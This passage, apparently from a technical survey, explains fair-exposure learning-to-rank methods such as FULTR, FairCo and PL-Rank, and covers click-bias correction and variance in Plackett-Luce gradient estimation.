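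The list-by-list measure favours re-ranking, however, since Fair-PG-Rank balances exposure over many lists. Re-ranking also sees the group labels of each new list.

On COMPAS, re-ranking did better than fairness training at nearly every setting, but its relevance estimates came from boosted trees, while the trained Plackett-Luce model was linear. Singh and colleagues describe the two models as equally expressive, which is doubtful. COMPAS is also an odd test of fair exposure, because relevance there is a defendant's predicted risk of violence, and a high position does not benefit the defendant.

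The MovieLens film-ratings experiment separates the two influences better. When a linear regression estimated relevance, re-ranking did about as well as Plackett-Luce training. With boosted trees, re-ranking did better at every setting, although the trees explained only 11% of the variation in ratings, compared with 9% for the regression. Switching to the better relevance model did not require a new fair ranker, while a Plackett-Luce model needs retraining for each change in the trade-off.

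## Can a fair ranker be trained on clicks?

Fair-PG-Rank needs a relevance label for every item in its training queries, but most sites have few labels and many clicks. People can only click on what they see, so an item's click count depends on both its relevance and the attention it received in the past.

Suppose a news site has two articles, each relevant to 40% of readers. It always puts one in first place, with exposure weight 1, and the other in third, with exposure weight 0.5. After 1,000 visits, the top article has 400 clicks and the other has 200. A designer who uses clicks as merit would conclude that the top article deserves twice the exposure, which it already gets. Any fixed order of two equally relevant articles would look fair by this measure, because their clicks are proportional to their exposure.

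The problem gets worse if the site also re-sorts by clicks. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes a site that starts the day with 20 articles in random order and then ranks them by how often people have read them. An article that gets an early read by chance moves up, where more people find it. Its read count never comes to reflect the share of readers who would want it, however many readers arrive.

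### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by dividing each click by its propensity, the probability that the user looked at that position. In the example, a click in third place counts as 1/0.5 = 2, so the lower article's 200 clicks become 400 and both articles have an estimated relevance of 0.4.

The correction works on average because a relevant item in a position with propensity $p$ gets a click with probability $p$, and the click counts as $1/p$, so the two factors cancel. But the estimates are noisy. If position $k$ has propensity $1/k$, a relevant item in 20th place gets a click on about one visit in 20, and that click counts as 20. If users never look at an item, it gets no clicks to reweight, and the site must occasionally rank it higher to learn anything about it.

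FULTR, the method of Yadav and colleagues, uses the weighted clicks for both parts of its objective. The estimated utility of a new list $\sigma$ adds up, over the clicked items, the item's new position weight divided by its old propensity. The estimated merit of a group adds up the weighted clicks of its members:

$$\widehat U(\sigma)=\sum_{d\ \text{clicked}}\frac{v_{\sigma(d)}}{p_d},\qquad \widehat M(G)=\sum_{d\in G\ \text{clicked}}\frac{1}{p_d}.$$

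Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over what users happen to look at.

### Why merit can't go in the denominator

Fair-PG-Rank's disparity divides exposure by merit, and an unbiased estimate of merit doesn't give an unbiased estimate of that ratio. Suppose a large publisher has two relevant articles, which the old ranking put in positions 1 and 2, and a small publisher has one. With $1/k$ weights, every user sees the first article and half see the second. The large publisher's estimated merit is 1 + 2 = 3 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages to the true value of 2. For simplicity, take the small publisher's merit of 1 as known.

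A fair policy divides the total exposure of 1.833 into 1.222 for the large publisher and 0.611 for the small one. The ratio form and the product form of the disparity then come out like this:

| What the user looked at | Estimated merit, large publisher | Difference of ratios | Difference of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of its articles | 3 | −0.204 | −0.611 |
| Only the first | 1 | +0.611 | +0.611 |
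| Average | 2 | +0.204 | 0 |

Under the ratio form, the large publisher appears to get too much exposure even though the policy is fair, and more data doesn't help. The average of $1/\widehat M$ is always at least as large as $1/M$, and the gap grows with the noise. A group whose items ranked low in the old list has the noisiest estimate, so it tends to look overexposed, and a penalty based on the ratio would reduce its exposure.

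Yadav and colleagues therefore use the product form:

$$\widehat D_{ij}(\pi\mid q)=\widehat M_q(G_j)\,\mathrm{Exp}_q(G_i\mid\pi)-\widehat M_q(G_i)\,\mathrm{Exp}_q(G_j\mid\pi).$$

Exposure and merit here are totals over a group's members. The exposures come from the new policy and don't depend on the logged clicks, so the only random quantities are the two merit estimates. Each appears once, multiplied by a constant, so the result is correct on average.

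### Averaging before squaring

The penalty has to treat a positive and a negative disparity alike, so FULTR squares it. It first averages the signed disparities over all training queries, and maximises

$$\widehat U(\pi\mid Q)-\lambda\left[\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\widehat D_{ij}(\pi\mid q)\right]^2 .$$

This lets unfairness in one query cancel unfairness in another, as in the earlier example of the site that favours men for director and women for assistant. The loss that Oosterhuis and colleagues list squares the product difference within each query, which prevents this cancellation.

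Yadav and colleagues present averaging the disparity before squaring it as a form of amortised fairness, but it also has a statistical advantage when the labels are clicks. In the publisher example, the fair policy's estimated disparity is either −0.611 or +0.611, so its square is 0.373 on every visit. A penalty that squared each estimate before averaging would never reach zero, and it would be lowest when the small publisher got 0.55 of exposure, 10% less than its fair share. Averaging the estimates from 1,000 such visits before squaring reduces the expected penalty to about 0.0004. A designer who wants fairness in every query therefore needs either relevance labels or many visits to the same query.

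The gradient of the squared penalty is twice the average disparity times the gradient of that average, which FULTR estimates with the log-derivative trick from 32 sampled lists per query. The average disparity multiplies every query's gradient, so if $G_i$ gets too much exposure overall, the penalty pushes its exposure down on every query, including those where it gets too little.

FULTR estimates the multiplier from a running average of the disparities of recent queries, since computing it exactly would require a pass over the whole data set at every step. The average is slightly out of date because the model has changed after those queries, but it is much less noisy than a single query's disparity. The designer chooses $\lambda$ by a sweep, as with Fair-PG-Rank.

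### Mistaken clicks

People also click on things that turn out to be irrelevant. Let $\epsilon_+$ be the chance that a user clicks on a relevant item after looking at it, and $\epsilon_-$ the chance for an irrelevant one. The average of a group's estimated merit is then

$$(\epsilon_+-\epsilon_-)\,M(G)+\epsilon_-\,|G| .$$

The second term grows with the size of the group regardless of its quality. Suppose a query has 20 candidates, with 2 relevant items in a group of 12 and 1 in a group of 8. If $\epsilon_+$ is 1 and $\epsilon_-$ is 0.1, the expected merit estimates for the two groups are 3.0 and 1.7. Their ratio is 1.76, while the true ratio is 2, so mistaken clicks move the merit rule part of the way towards equal exposure per item.

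Subtracting $\epsilon_-|G|$ from each group's estimate corrects this. The merits become 1.8 and 0.9, which are in the right ratio, and the remaining factor of 0.9 can be absorbed into $\lambda$. Utility doesn't need the correction because every list fills the same positions, so mistaken clicks add the same amount to each list's estimated DCG and don't change which list is best.

To measure $\epsilon_-$, a site can insert an item it knows is irrelevant. If that item sits in a position with weight 0.5 and 5% of users click on it, $\epsilon_-$ is 0.1. This assumes that mistakes are equally likely at every position, which is doubtful if people trust whatever is on top.

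### What FULTR did on simulated clicks

Yadav and colleagues simulated clicks on two data sets with full relevance labels. On the Microsoft web-search data, they counted the top two of five relevance grades as relevant and built queries with 20 pages each, 3 of them relevant. They split the pages into two groups at the 40th percentile of a page-quality score. On German Credit, each query had 20 loan applicants, 2 of them creditworthy, grouped by whether the loan was for a radio or television. A ranker trained on 1% of the labels produced the lists shown to simulated users, who examined position $k$ with probability $1/k$.

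FULTR was trained with the fairness term switched off and some mistaken clicks in the data. As the number of clicks grew, its DCG approached that of the same model trained on true labels. LambdaRank and the plain policy-gradient ranker PG-Rank, which both treated clicks as relevance, barely improved with more data.

As the fairness weight $\lambda$ rose, FULTR's disparity fell close to zero on both data sets, and its DCG fell too. Fair-PG-Rank's DCG also fell, but its disparity grew. This is likely because it enforced proportionality to the wrong merits, so a higher $\lambda$ enforced the error more strictly. Using the weighted clicks in its ratio did not fix the problem.

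The comparison favours FULTR in one way. The test measure was the squared average disparity, which FULTR minimises, whereas Fair-PG-Rank penalises disparity separately for each query and in one direction only. Yadav and colleagues suspect that both this mismatch and the click bias contributed to the result, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Ablations of FULTR give cleaner evidence. Without any click weighting, it had lower DCG and couldn't bring the disparity to zero. With weighting for utility only, DCG recovered but the disparity stayed higher, even at large values of $\lambda$. With 120,000 training clicks, the full method nearly matched a policy trained on true labels. When users clicked on a tenth of the irrelevant pages they looked at, only the version with the noise correction reached zero disparity. Increasing the clicks from 36,000 to 120,000 did not help the uncorrected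 version, as expected, since more data doesn't remove bias.

Fairness across more groups requires more data. With seven groups and 4,000 clicks, a substantial disparity remained at the largest $\lambda$, but with 12,000 clicks it came close to zero. Fairness to individual items is not feasible because a single item gets too few clicks.

### The post-processing baseline

The other rival first estimated relevance from clicks with a bias-corrected regression and then re-ranked with Equity of Attention, the method of Biega and colleagues that corrects earlier lists in later ones. It reached almost zero disparity on German Credit but failed on the Microsoft data. When Yadav and colleagues gave it the true relevances, it succeeded there too, so the fault lay in the regression:

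| Data set | Error in one group's relevance | Error in the other's |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | −14.05% | −0.09% |
| German Credit | −15.86% | −19.47% |

The German Credit regression was less accurate overall, but its errors did little harm because proportional exposure depends only on the ratio of the two groups' merits. It underestimated both groups by similar amounts, which shifts that ratio by about 4%. On the Microsoft data the ratio shifts by 14%, and one group loses that much exposure relative to the other. An unbiased training loss doesn't prevent this, since a model that can't fit all the data may have most of its error on one group.

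The result is evidence against a two-step method whose first step ignores groups, but it is weaker evidence against post-processing in general. The designer could rescale each group's predictions so that their total matches the group's weighted clicks, which FULTR uses as its merit estimates. The baselines don't include this fix.

### When the position weights are wrong

The simulated users behaved exactly as the correction assumes, and FULTR was given their position weights. A real site has to estimate the weights, most safely by swapping items between positions and comparing how often people click on them. Estimating the weights from ordinary logs is riskier because search engines already put the most relevant results on top, as *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) points out.

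Suppose items in first place have an average relevance of 0.8 and items in third place 0.4, and the true weight of third place is 0.5. The click rates are then 80% and 20%. A designer who attributed the whole drop to position would set the third weight to 0.25. Each click there would count as 4 instead of 2, and the third-place items would seem as relevant as those in first place. The designer would therefore overestimate the merit of a group that the old ranker placed low for good reason.

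Clicks on one results page also depend on each other. The same work found that in the logs of the Chinese search engine Baidu, about two thirds of the sessions with any click had exactly one, and only 1.2% had more than two. FULTR's simulated users had three relevant pages and clicked every one they looked at. If real users stop once they have what they need, clicks will understate the merit of a group with several relevant items.

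People also differ in how far down they read. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) notes that the usual methods estimate one set of weights for an average user and are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased when browsing habits vary. This matters most for group fairness if people who read far down the list and people who stop early prefer different groups' items.

### FairCo: correcting exposure as users arrive

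FULTR learns once from old logs. FairCo, the method of Morik and colleagues, learns while the site is running, and adjusts each new list to make up for the unfairness of earlier ones. It keeps a running average of each group's exposure and divides it by the group's estimated merit. An item in a group that has fallen behind gets a bonus, and the site sorts by

$$\widehat R(d\mid x)+\lambda\,\mathrm{err}_\tau(d),\qquad \mathrm{err}_\tau(d)=(\tau-1)\,\max_i \widehat D_{\tau-1}(G_i,G),$$

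where $\widehat R(d\mid x)$ is the estimated relevance of item $d$ to the current user, $\tau$ counts the users so far and $G$ is the item's own group. $\widehat D$ is the difference between two groups' ratios of average exposure to merit. The bonus is zero for the group that is furthest ahead. Engineers call this a proportional controller, because the correction is proportional to the error.

Items A and B from the earlier sections have relevance 0.8 and 0.6, and each is in its own group. If their merits are already known, every list with A first adds 0.198 to the accumulated gap. With $\lambda=0.01$, B comes first only when its bonus exceeds 0.2, which requires a gap above 20. The gap reaches that level after 101 users. The next user sees B first, which reduces the gap by 0.878, and from then on B comes first about once in every five or six lists. This gives the same 81.6% and 18.4% split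 as the linear programme, without solving a programme or drawing rankings by lottery.

The accumulated gap stays near 20, so the average disparity is about 0.02 after 1,000 users and 0.002 after 10,000. Morik and colleagues prove that the disparity shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$ for any positive $\lambda$, however unfair the past was. With a larger $\lambda$, the ranker reacts sooner, but the rankings can swing back and forth. The theorem requires the estimated merits to have settled, and it guarantees fairness only relative to those estimates, even if they are wrong. It also requires that no group get more than its share when it is at the bottom, which rules out cases like the page with relevances 0.9 and 0.3.

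FairCo also makes its estimates from weighted clicks. It trains a neural network to predict an item's relevance to a particular user, with a loss that equals the ordinary squared error on average. Yadav and colleagues used the same loss for the regression that failed on the Microsoft data. But FairCo calculates a group's merit directly from the weighted clicks on its items, averaged over all users, so uneven errors in the network affect the order of items without distorting the groups' shares. The post-processing baseline used by Yadav and colleagues is therefore not a test of FairCo.

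Morik and colleagues simulated readers of 30 news articles from left-leaning and right-leaning sources. The error in relevance estimated from raw click counts stayed at about 0.25, while the error with weighted clicks approached zero. They then gave right-leaning articles a head start by making the first readers all right-leaning. Sorting by clicks was the most sensitive to the head start. Sorting by corrected relevance wasn't affected by it but stayed unfair. Only FairCo kept unfairness low throughout, with a small loss of NDCG. A linear programme solved for each user did no better than FairCo and took far more computing. Results were similar for 100 films from five production companies, with simulated viewers based on real ratings.

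The film test also included a version that made clicks, rather than exposure, proportional to merit. This version could make exposure less fair, so a site can't assume that meeting one criterion will also meet the other.

FairCo and FULTR suit different sites. FairCo needs group labels and running totals while it serves users, and it works best when the same items come up repeatedly. FULTR, like Fair-PG-Rank, needs group labels only in training, but it can't detect whether its lists have become less fair since then.

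### Recent work on live feedback

Later online methods mostly keep FairCo's running account but change its inputs. *Maximizing Marginal Fairness for Dynamic Learning to Rank* (2021) tracks groups' exposure within the first $k$ positions. *Beyond Exposure* changes the relevance estimate, dividing an item's total clicks by its total exposure after adding a small amount of artificial exposure and the clicks it would get at the query's average click rate. Suppose an item has appeared once, in fifth place, and got a click. Plain inverse propensity scoring estimates its relevance as 1/0.387 = 2.58, which is impossible for a probability. With an average click rate of 0.3 and one unit of added exposure, the newer formula gives 1.3/1.387 = 0.94.

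The same method adds a bonus for uncertain items when it estimates how useful they are to the user, but leaves the bonus out of their merit. An uncertain item can therefore get a trial near the top without its uncertainty entitling it to more exposure. The method had lower unfairness than FairCo and the other baselines, but unfairness was measured using providers' simulated income, and the simulation again treated the position weights as known.

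In *FARE*, Chinta, Tran and Katukuri (2026) directly compare a controller with a policy-gradient agent. The task, which comes from financial services, is to give each content category a fixed share of first places. Using logs from a video app, they set a target of 20% for each of five categories. The controller, which resembles FairCo but makes larger corrections where the click predictions are uncertain, removed 91.8% of the deviation from the targets. The policy-gradient agent removed 27.0%, and its results varied a lot between runs. The estimated loss of engagement was 0.19% for the controller and 0.10% for the agent.

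They blame the agent's poor result on weak feedback, since one list hardly changes a share that builds up over thousands of users. FULTR doesn't face this problem in the same form, because it computes the exposure of every sampled list and differentiates the penalty itself. When the researchers added a strong diversity bonus in tests on synthetic data, the controller's deviation rose from 0.024 to 0.632, while that of a network trained by random search rose only from 0.034 to 0.088. The targets in these tests were equal shares, which don't require estimates of merit, and no user saw the re-ranked lists.

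FairCo can also enforce its fairness rule but fail to meet a platform's other goals, such as keeping users. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* tested it in a simulation based on data from a Japanese dating service, where most pairs of people would never match. FairCo retained fewer users than recommending the most likely matches did. When matches are that rare, spreading exposure more evenly uses up many of the few chances for a match.

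## How can the gradient be made cheap and stable?

Fair-PG-Rank and FULTR both estimate their gradients from a few sampled lists per query, and the estimates are noisy. The plain policy gradient multiplies a list's reward by the gradient of that list's probability. Every item therefore gets credit or blame for the whole list's reward, including the part that comes from items ranked above it, which it didn't affect.

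Suppose A has relevance 1, B and C have relevance 0, and all three have the same score. The program samples the list A, B, C, which has a DCG of 1. The plain estimate for this list is +0.67 for A's score, +0.17 for B's and −0.83 for C's, although the true gradient is −0.06 for both B and C. The errors cancel on average over all lists. For example, A, C, B is just as likely and swaps the estimates for B and C. But a training step that uses only a few lists moves the scores in a partly random direction. Longer lists make this worse. In a full list of 100 items with equal scores, the estimate for the last item is −4.19 times the list's reward.

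*Low-variance estimation in the Plackett-Luce model via quasi-Monte Carlo sampling* (2022) notes that the noise in this way of training slows learning and that drawing the lists can take a lot of computation. Researchers have worked on both problems.

### Drawing a list with one sort

A program can draw a Plackett-Luce list by adding Gumbel noise to the scores and sorting once. To get the noise for each item, it draws a random number $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 and computes $-\log(-\log\zeta)$.

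If the random numbers for the three items with scores 2, 1 and 0 are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, the noise is −0.19, 2.25 and 0.37. The noisy scores are then 1.81, 3.25 and 0.37, so the second item comes first. The method is exact because each item's probability of having the highest noisy score equals its softmax probability, and the same holds for the remaining items once the top item is removed. Sampling a list therefore takes about as much computation as sorting it.

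Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling replaces independent random draws with sequences that cover the range more evenly, so the same number of sampled lists gives a less noisy gradient.

### Crediting each placement separately

An item placed third can't change the reward from the first two positions. The placement estimator therefore multiplies the gradient of each draw only by the reward from that position downwards. For the list A, B, C, the first draw gets a reward of 1 and the second gets 0. The estimates become +0.67 for A and −0.33 for both B and C, so the two irrelevant items are at least treated alike.

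*Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* introduced this estimator in 2021 and compared it with the plain gradient on three large web-search data sets. The plain gradient had severe trouble converging with 10 sampled lists per query and needed 1,000 to get close to the best result, while the placement estimator got close with 100.

Large search systems have a similar credit problem because the first stage retrieves candidates and the second decides which of them users see. *Credit-assigned Policy Gradient for Early Stage Retrieval in Two-stage Ranking* (2026) trains the first stage with a reward that accounts for the second stage's choice probabilities. Its experiments used large batches to control the noise of the plain gradient.

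### PL-Rank

The placement estimator can still lower the score of the better item when it samples few lists. Suppose a page has one place, A has relevance 1 and B has 0.5, but A's score is so low that it gets the place only 20% of the time. The gradient estimate for A's score is +0.8 when A is drawn and −0.1 when B is drawn. Over many draws, these average to the true gradient of 0.08. But if each step samples five lists, 33% of steps never draw A, and those steps lower its score.

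The second version of PL-Rank, the algorithm that the 2021 work built on the placement estimator, fixes this. It separates an item's own reward from the reward of the items below it, and weights the item's own reward by the probability of drawing it, whether or not it was drawn. The estimate for A is then 0 when A is drawn and +0.1 when B is drawn. The average is the same, and no sample pushes A in the wrong direction.

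The three methods trained for the same amount of time, and the number of sampled lists grew from 10 to 100 over the first 40 passes through the data. On the Yahoo data, the plain gradient reached a DCG@5 of 11.03 in 100 minutes, the placement estimator 11.31 and PL-Rank 11.42. Part of PL-Rank's gain came from speed, because it computes its gradient with a custom formula instead of using general-purpose machine-learning software.

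That formula still looped over every item at every position. With $N$ sampled lists of length $K$ and $D$ candidates, its cost grew with $N\cdot K\cdot D$. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Learning-to-Rank at the Speed of Sampling*, removed the double loop. Let $R_k$ be the reward from position $k$ downwards, and let $S_k$ be the sum of $e^{h}$ over the items still unplaced at step $k$. The chance of drawing item $i$ at that step is $e^{h_i}/S_k$, and $S_k$ is the same for every item. So $e^{h_i}$ can come out of the sum, and a sampled list's estimate for item $i$ is

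$$R_{\text{rank}(i)+1}+e^{h_i}\left(u_i\sum_{k\le \text{rank}(i)}\frac{v_k}{S_k}-\sum_{k\le \text{rank}(i)}\frac{R_k}{S_k}\right).$$

The program computes the running sums once per list and reuses them for all the items. The total cost, including the sort, now grows with $N(D+K\log D)$. On Istella, a web-search data set with about 315 pages per query, one pass through the data with 100 sampled lists took this many minutes:

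| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticRank (an earlier rival) | 2.79 | 4.61 | 51.94 |
| PL-Rank-2 | 1.96 | 2.87 | 27.07 |
| PL-Rank-3 (the 2022 version) | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.72 |

The savings are large for long lists and modest for short ones. Oosterhuis also found that StochasticRank made better use of each sampled list on the Yahoo data, so PL-Rank-3 performed better mostly because it completed more passes in the same time.

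### Fairness as adjusted relevance

PL-Rank can also train for fairness. If an objective depends on the rankings only through the items' exposures, the algorithm can replace each item's relevance with the objective's derivative with respect to that item's exposure.

In the earlier example, A and B have relevance 0.8 and 0.6 and each is in its own group. Under Fair-PG-Rank's objective with DCG as the utility, the adjusted relevance is $0.8-\lambda/0.8$ for A and $0.6+\lambda/0.6$ for B as long as the disparity is positive. At $\lambda=0.05$ these are 0.738 and 0.683, so training still pushes A up. They tie at 0.714 when $\lambda$ is 0.069, which is the threshold from the previous derivation. The training penalty therefore works like the bonus in the linear programme.

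The 2021 experiments tested this on a product-form disparity between individual items. PL-Rank and the placement estimator reduced the disparity faster than the plain gradient did, but they hardly differed from each other.

These gradients only need to be computed with respect to the scores, so different kinds of model can produce the scores. *Estimating the Hessian Matrix of Ranking Objectives for Stochastic Learning to Rank* (2024) extends PL-Rank to second derivatives to train boosted decision trees. Policy-gradient training can therefore use the kind of trees that beat Singh and Joachims's neural network in 2019, although their own version of the method did not use trees. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) applies a Plackett-Luce model to a language model's item scores and trains the language model with the policy gradient.

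### Baselines and exact sums

The 2021 comparison used the plain gradient without a baseline correction, though Singh and Joachims had used one in 2019, so it probably overstated the advantage of the newer estimators.

Besides baselines, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2026) use exact sums over the next placement, which they call partial marginalisation. The first position needs no sampling, since its expected reward is the sum over all items of softmax probability times relevance. For each later position, the method takes the items that a sampled list has already placed and sums over every item that could come next. With 100 sampled lists of 10 items from 125 candidates, the plain method uses 1,000 partial lists and partial marginalisation uses 120,500. In the example with a single position, the sum gives A's gradient of 0.08 without noise.

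The example with one relevant item and two irrelevant ones is small enough to compute the noise exactly. The table gives the standard deviation of the gradient estimate from one sampled list. The true gradients are +0.118 for A and −0.059 for B.

| Estimator | Noise for A | Noise for B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Each placement | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| PL-Rank-2 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Exact sums over the next placement | 0.19 | 0.27 |
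| Whole list with a baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Exposure-based, with a baseline | 0.08 | 0.06 |

A simple baseline does more for the oldest estimator than any of the cleverer formulas do without one. (The table uses the exact average as the baseline.)

### Estimating exposure first

The last row of the table is the main proposal of Oosterhuis and colleagues. Their program doesn't estimate the gradient of a particular objective. It estimates the exposure of every item from $S$ sampled lists,

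$$e_i\approx\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k\,p^{(s)}_k(i),$$

where $p^{(s)}_k(i)$ is the chance of drawing item $i$ at position $k$ after the items that list $s$ has already placed. The gradient of $e_i$ has two parts. A change in the scores alters the chance of drawing item $i$ next, and it also alters the chance that the sampled items came before it. Each item gets its own baseline, which is its expected exposure.

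The chain rule does the rest. The derivative of the loss with respect to each exposure is ordinary calculus, which the machine-learning software does automatically, and only the step from scores to exposures needs sampling. The programmer calls one function that returns the exposures and can then write any differentiable loss on them. A fairness loss takes about three lines. For the six job applicants, this would be the Fair-PG-Rank objective without its entropy term:

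```
e = exposure(scores, weights, key, 100)
gap = e[men].mean()/u[men].mean() - e[women].mean()/u[women].mean()
loss = -(e * u).sum() + lam * maximum(gap, 0)
```

As with Fair-PG-Rank, `gap` can still have the wrong sign when it is estimated from only a few sampled lists. Estimates of losses that square or divide exposures are also biased when there are few lists.

### What the 2026 tests found

Oosterhuis and colleagues trained rankers for up to 15,000 passes through two web-search data sets and averaged the results over 25 runs. With 100 sampled lists per query, the NDCG@10 on test queries was:

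| Estimator | MSLR-Web30k | Istella-S |
|---|---|---|
| PL-Rank-3 | 0.4557 | 0.7226 |
| Whole list with a baseline | 0.4773 | 0.7461 |
| Each placement, with a baseline | 0.4788 | 0.7461 |
| Exact sums, with a baseline | 0.4778 | 0.7450 |
| Exposure-based | 0.4815 | 0.7458 |

On MSLR, the exposure-based estimator beat the placement estimator by 0.6%, a small but statistically significant difference. On Istella-S it had no lead. It learned faster, though, needing about 2,500 passes where the others needed about 7,500. With only two sampled lists it did worse than the placement estimator, probably because two lists are too few for a good baseline.

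Baselines affected the results more than anything else. Without them, the methods ranked as expected, with the whole-list estimator worst and the exact sums best. Adding baselines greatly improved every method except PL-Rank, which has none, and the exact sums over all positions then ranked last among the methods with baselines. Oosterhuis and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between that estimator's gradient, which depends on the items already placed, and its baseline, which doesn't.

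PL-Rank did badly for a different reason. Its performance on both training and test queries began to collapse within the first 250 passes, so overfitting wasn't the cause. The earlier studies had mostly stopped too soon to show this, and they had used 64-bit numbers, while the new tests used 32-bit ones, as is usual on graphics processors.

The 2022 algorithm can lose precision because it updates the sum $S_k$ by subtracting each placed item's $e^{h}$. Suppose one item has a score of 20 and two others have a score of 0. The sum should be 485,165,195 + 1 + 1, but 32-bit numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the two small terms are lost to rounding. Subtracting the first item after it is placed then leaves 0 instead of 2, and the program has to divide by that sum. With 64-bit numbers the error is negligible. The exposure-based program avoids the subtraction by storing probabilities as logarithms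 and adding up each list from the bottom.

PL-Rank also ran with a much smaller neural network than the other methods because it performed better that way. The 0.026 gap between it and the exposure-based estimator on MSLR therefore reflects its instability and weaker model, rather than the PL-Rank formula itself. PL-Rank may be a sensible choice in 64-bit arithmetic, with few passes and no graphics processor.

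On graphics processors, the extra sums add almost no time. With up to 100 sampled lists, the time per pass barely changed with the number of lists, and the exposure-based estimator was as fast as the standard ones. PL-Rank was the fastest in that range but the slowest above 500 lists. Sampling more than 100 lists barely improved quality.

For fairness, the advantage of the new exposure-based estimator is simplicity. Oosterhuis and colleagues trained on fairness losses in ratio form, in product form, and in a form that compares the whole distribution of exposure with that of relevance. Because PL-Rank was too unstable, they compared the new estimator with the placement estimator, using adjusted relevances. With 100 lists, the two gave similar results on all the losses. The ratio loss, for example, was 28.06 for the exposure-based estimator and 28.23 for the placement estimator on MSLR, and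 9.53 against 9.48 on Istella-S. With two lists, the new estimator did better on some losses, such as the ratio loss on Istella-S (11.55 against 14.23).

These tests compare individual items, not groups, and train on one loss at a time, so they don't trace the trade-off between fairness and utility. The ratio loss also depends heavily on the merit assigned to irrelevant pages, which the researchers set to 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero. An irrelevant page with an exposure of 0.1 then has a ratio of 10, so these pages probably dominate the loss.

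### The error in the published gradient

While preparing the final version, Oosterhuis and colleagues found that their exposure gradient was wrong because of a mistake in the baseline, and they added a correction at the end of the paper.

Subtracting a constant from a reward is harmless only if the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to 1. For one item's exposure, the published formula counts the outcomes "first place" to "$K$th place". If the list shows only the top 10 of 125 pages, an item can also be left out. Subtracting the baseline $b_i$ at each place therefore gives

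$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(v_k-b_i)\,P_{ik}=e_i-b_i\,P(i\text{ is in the list}),$$

and the last term changes with the scores. The estimator gives an item too little credit for getting into the list.

A page with one place, of weight 1, shows how far this can go. Let A have relevance 0.8 and B 0.6, and train for utility alone. A should end up in the place every time. If A gets it with probability $p$, the true gradient on the score gap is $p(1-p)(0.8-0.6)$, which is always positive. The published formula gives

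$$p(1-p)\big[0.8(1-p)-0.6\,p\big],$$

which is zero at $p=0.571$. Training stops there, with exposure exactly proportional to relevance, although nobody asked for fairness. Users lose 11% of DCG.

The damage in a top-10 list should be much smaller. If an item is almost certain to appear, its probability of appearing hardly changes, and if it almost never appears, its baseline is near zero. The error mainly affects items near the cut-off, where the position weight is only 0.289. Also, sorting by the trained scores would still put A above B in the example. This may be why the flawed estimator did so well on NDCG.

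The corrected version adds "left out of the list" as one more outcome, with an exposure of zero, and subtracts the baseline there too. In the example, the two baseline terms cancel and the true gradient returns. (One printed formula in the correction also multiplies by the probability of the sampled list, which the sampling already accounts for. The accompanying code leaves that factor out.)

Oosterhuis and colleagues had no time to rerun the experiments before publication and said that a follow-up study would include the corrected estimator. The 0.4815 figure and the fairness results were therefore obtained with the flawed gradient. The results for the other estimators, including the benefit of baselines and the collapse of PL-Rank, don't depend on that gradient.

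### Alternatives to Plackett-Luce

*Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) gets a smooth gradient without sampling by using a differentiable sorting network. An ordinary sorting network repeatedly compares two items and swaps them if they are out of order. The differentiable version instead mixes the two items according to the difference in their scores. This produces a doubly stochastic matrix, like the one in the linear programme, from which both exposure and NDCG can be computed directly. The method leaves an existing recommender unchanged and trains a small add-on that adjusts its scores. Because the matrix describes a softened sort, a site that shows users the ordinary sorted list can deliver different exposures from those in training.

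*Probabilistic Permutation Graph Search* (Vardasbi, Sarvi and de Rijke, 2022) keeps the policy gradient but replaces the Plackett-Luce distribution. Its policy consists of a reference list and, for each pair of items, a probability of reversing that pair. For six job applicants, this gives 15 pair probabilities, compared with 5 free parameters in a Plackett-Luce model.

Some combinations of reversals are impossible. If the reference list is A, B, C, reversing only A and C would put C before A, A before B, and B before C. Drawing combinations until one works would be slow, so the method splits the list in half, samples an order for each half, and merges the two while adjusting the probabilities to rule out impossible results. This is fast, but the lists don't follow the intended distribution exactly.

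During training, the program replaces the reference list whenever it samples a better one. This helps with rare queries, where the site may show only one list. Vardasbi and colleagues measured how far the groups' exposures were from the target that Raj and Ekstrand recommend, which is the exposure the groups would get if only equally relevant items were shuffled. On three data sets, a single list from Vardasbi and colleagues' method was closer to this target than the Plackett-Luce policy was after 32 lists.

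The results were weaker for merit-proportional exposure. When a trained model estimated the relevances, both methods made the ranking less fair than before correction, and the linear programme did best. With the true relevance labels, permutation graphs beat every other method on both measures.

A designer can also forbid some reversals by setting their probabilities to zero. Keeping the original order within each group leaves only 9 of the six applicants' 15 pairs open to reversal, since swapping two men doesn't improve fairness between the groups. In the experiments, this restriction noticeably raised NDCG@10 and worsened the exposure-to-merit ratio by less than 3%. Unlike Fair-PG-Rank, however, the method learns a separate set of probabilities for each query, so it can't rank the results of a query it hasn't processed.

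## How do exposure criteria differ from criteria for the top of the list?

All the rules so far add up attention position by position and average it over the lists that a policy produces. Other rules count the group members in the first $k$ places of a list, called a prefix, and compare that number with a target share. Anyone can check such a rule by looking at one page of results.

*A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) still uses the simplest criterion for the top of the list, the difference between the fractions of the two groups that reach the top $k$. In the men-first list of six job applicants with $k=3$, all of the men and none of the women reach the top $k$, so the difference is −1, the worst possible value. With $k=6$, the difference is zero for any order, so the result depends on the choice of $k$.

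### Averaging over several cut-offs

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, avoid choosing one cut-off by checking the list after every ten places. Write $S_i$ for the number of protected people in the top $i$, $S$ for their number in the whole list, and $N$ for the length of the list. The gap at place $i$ is then $d_i=|S_i/i-S/N|$, and their first measure is

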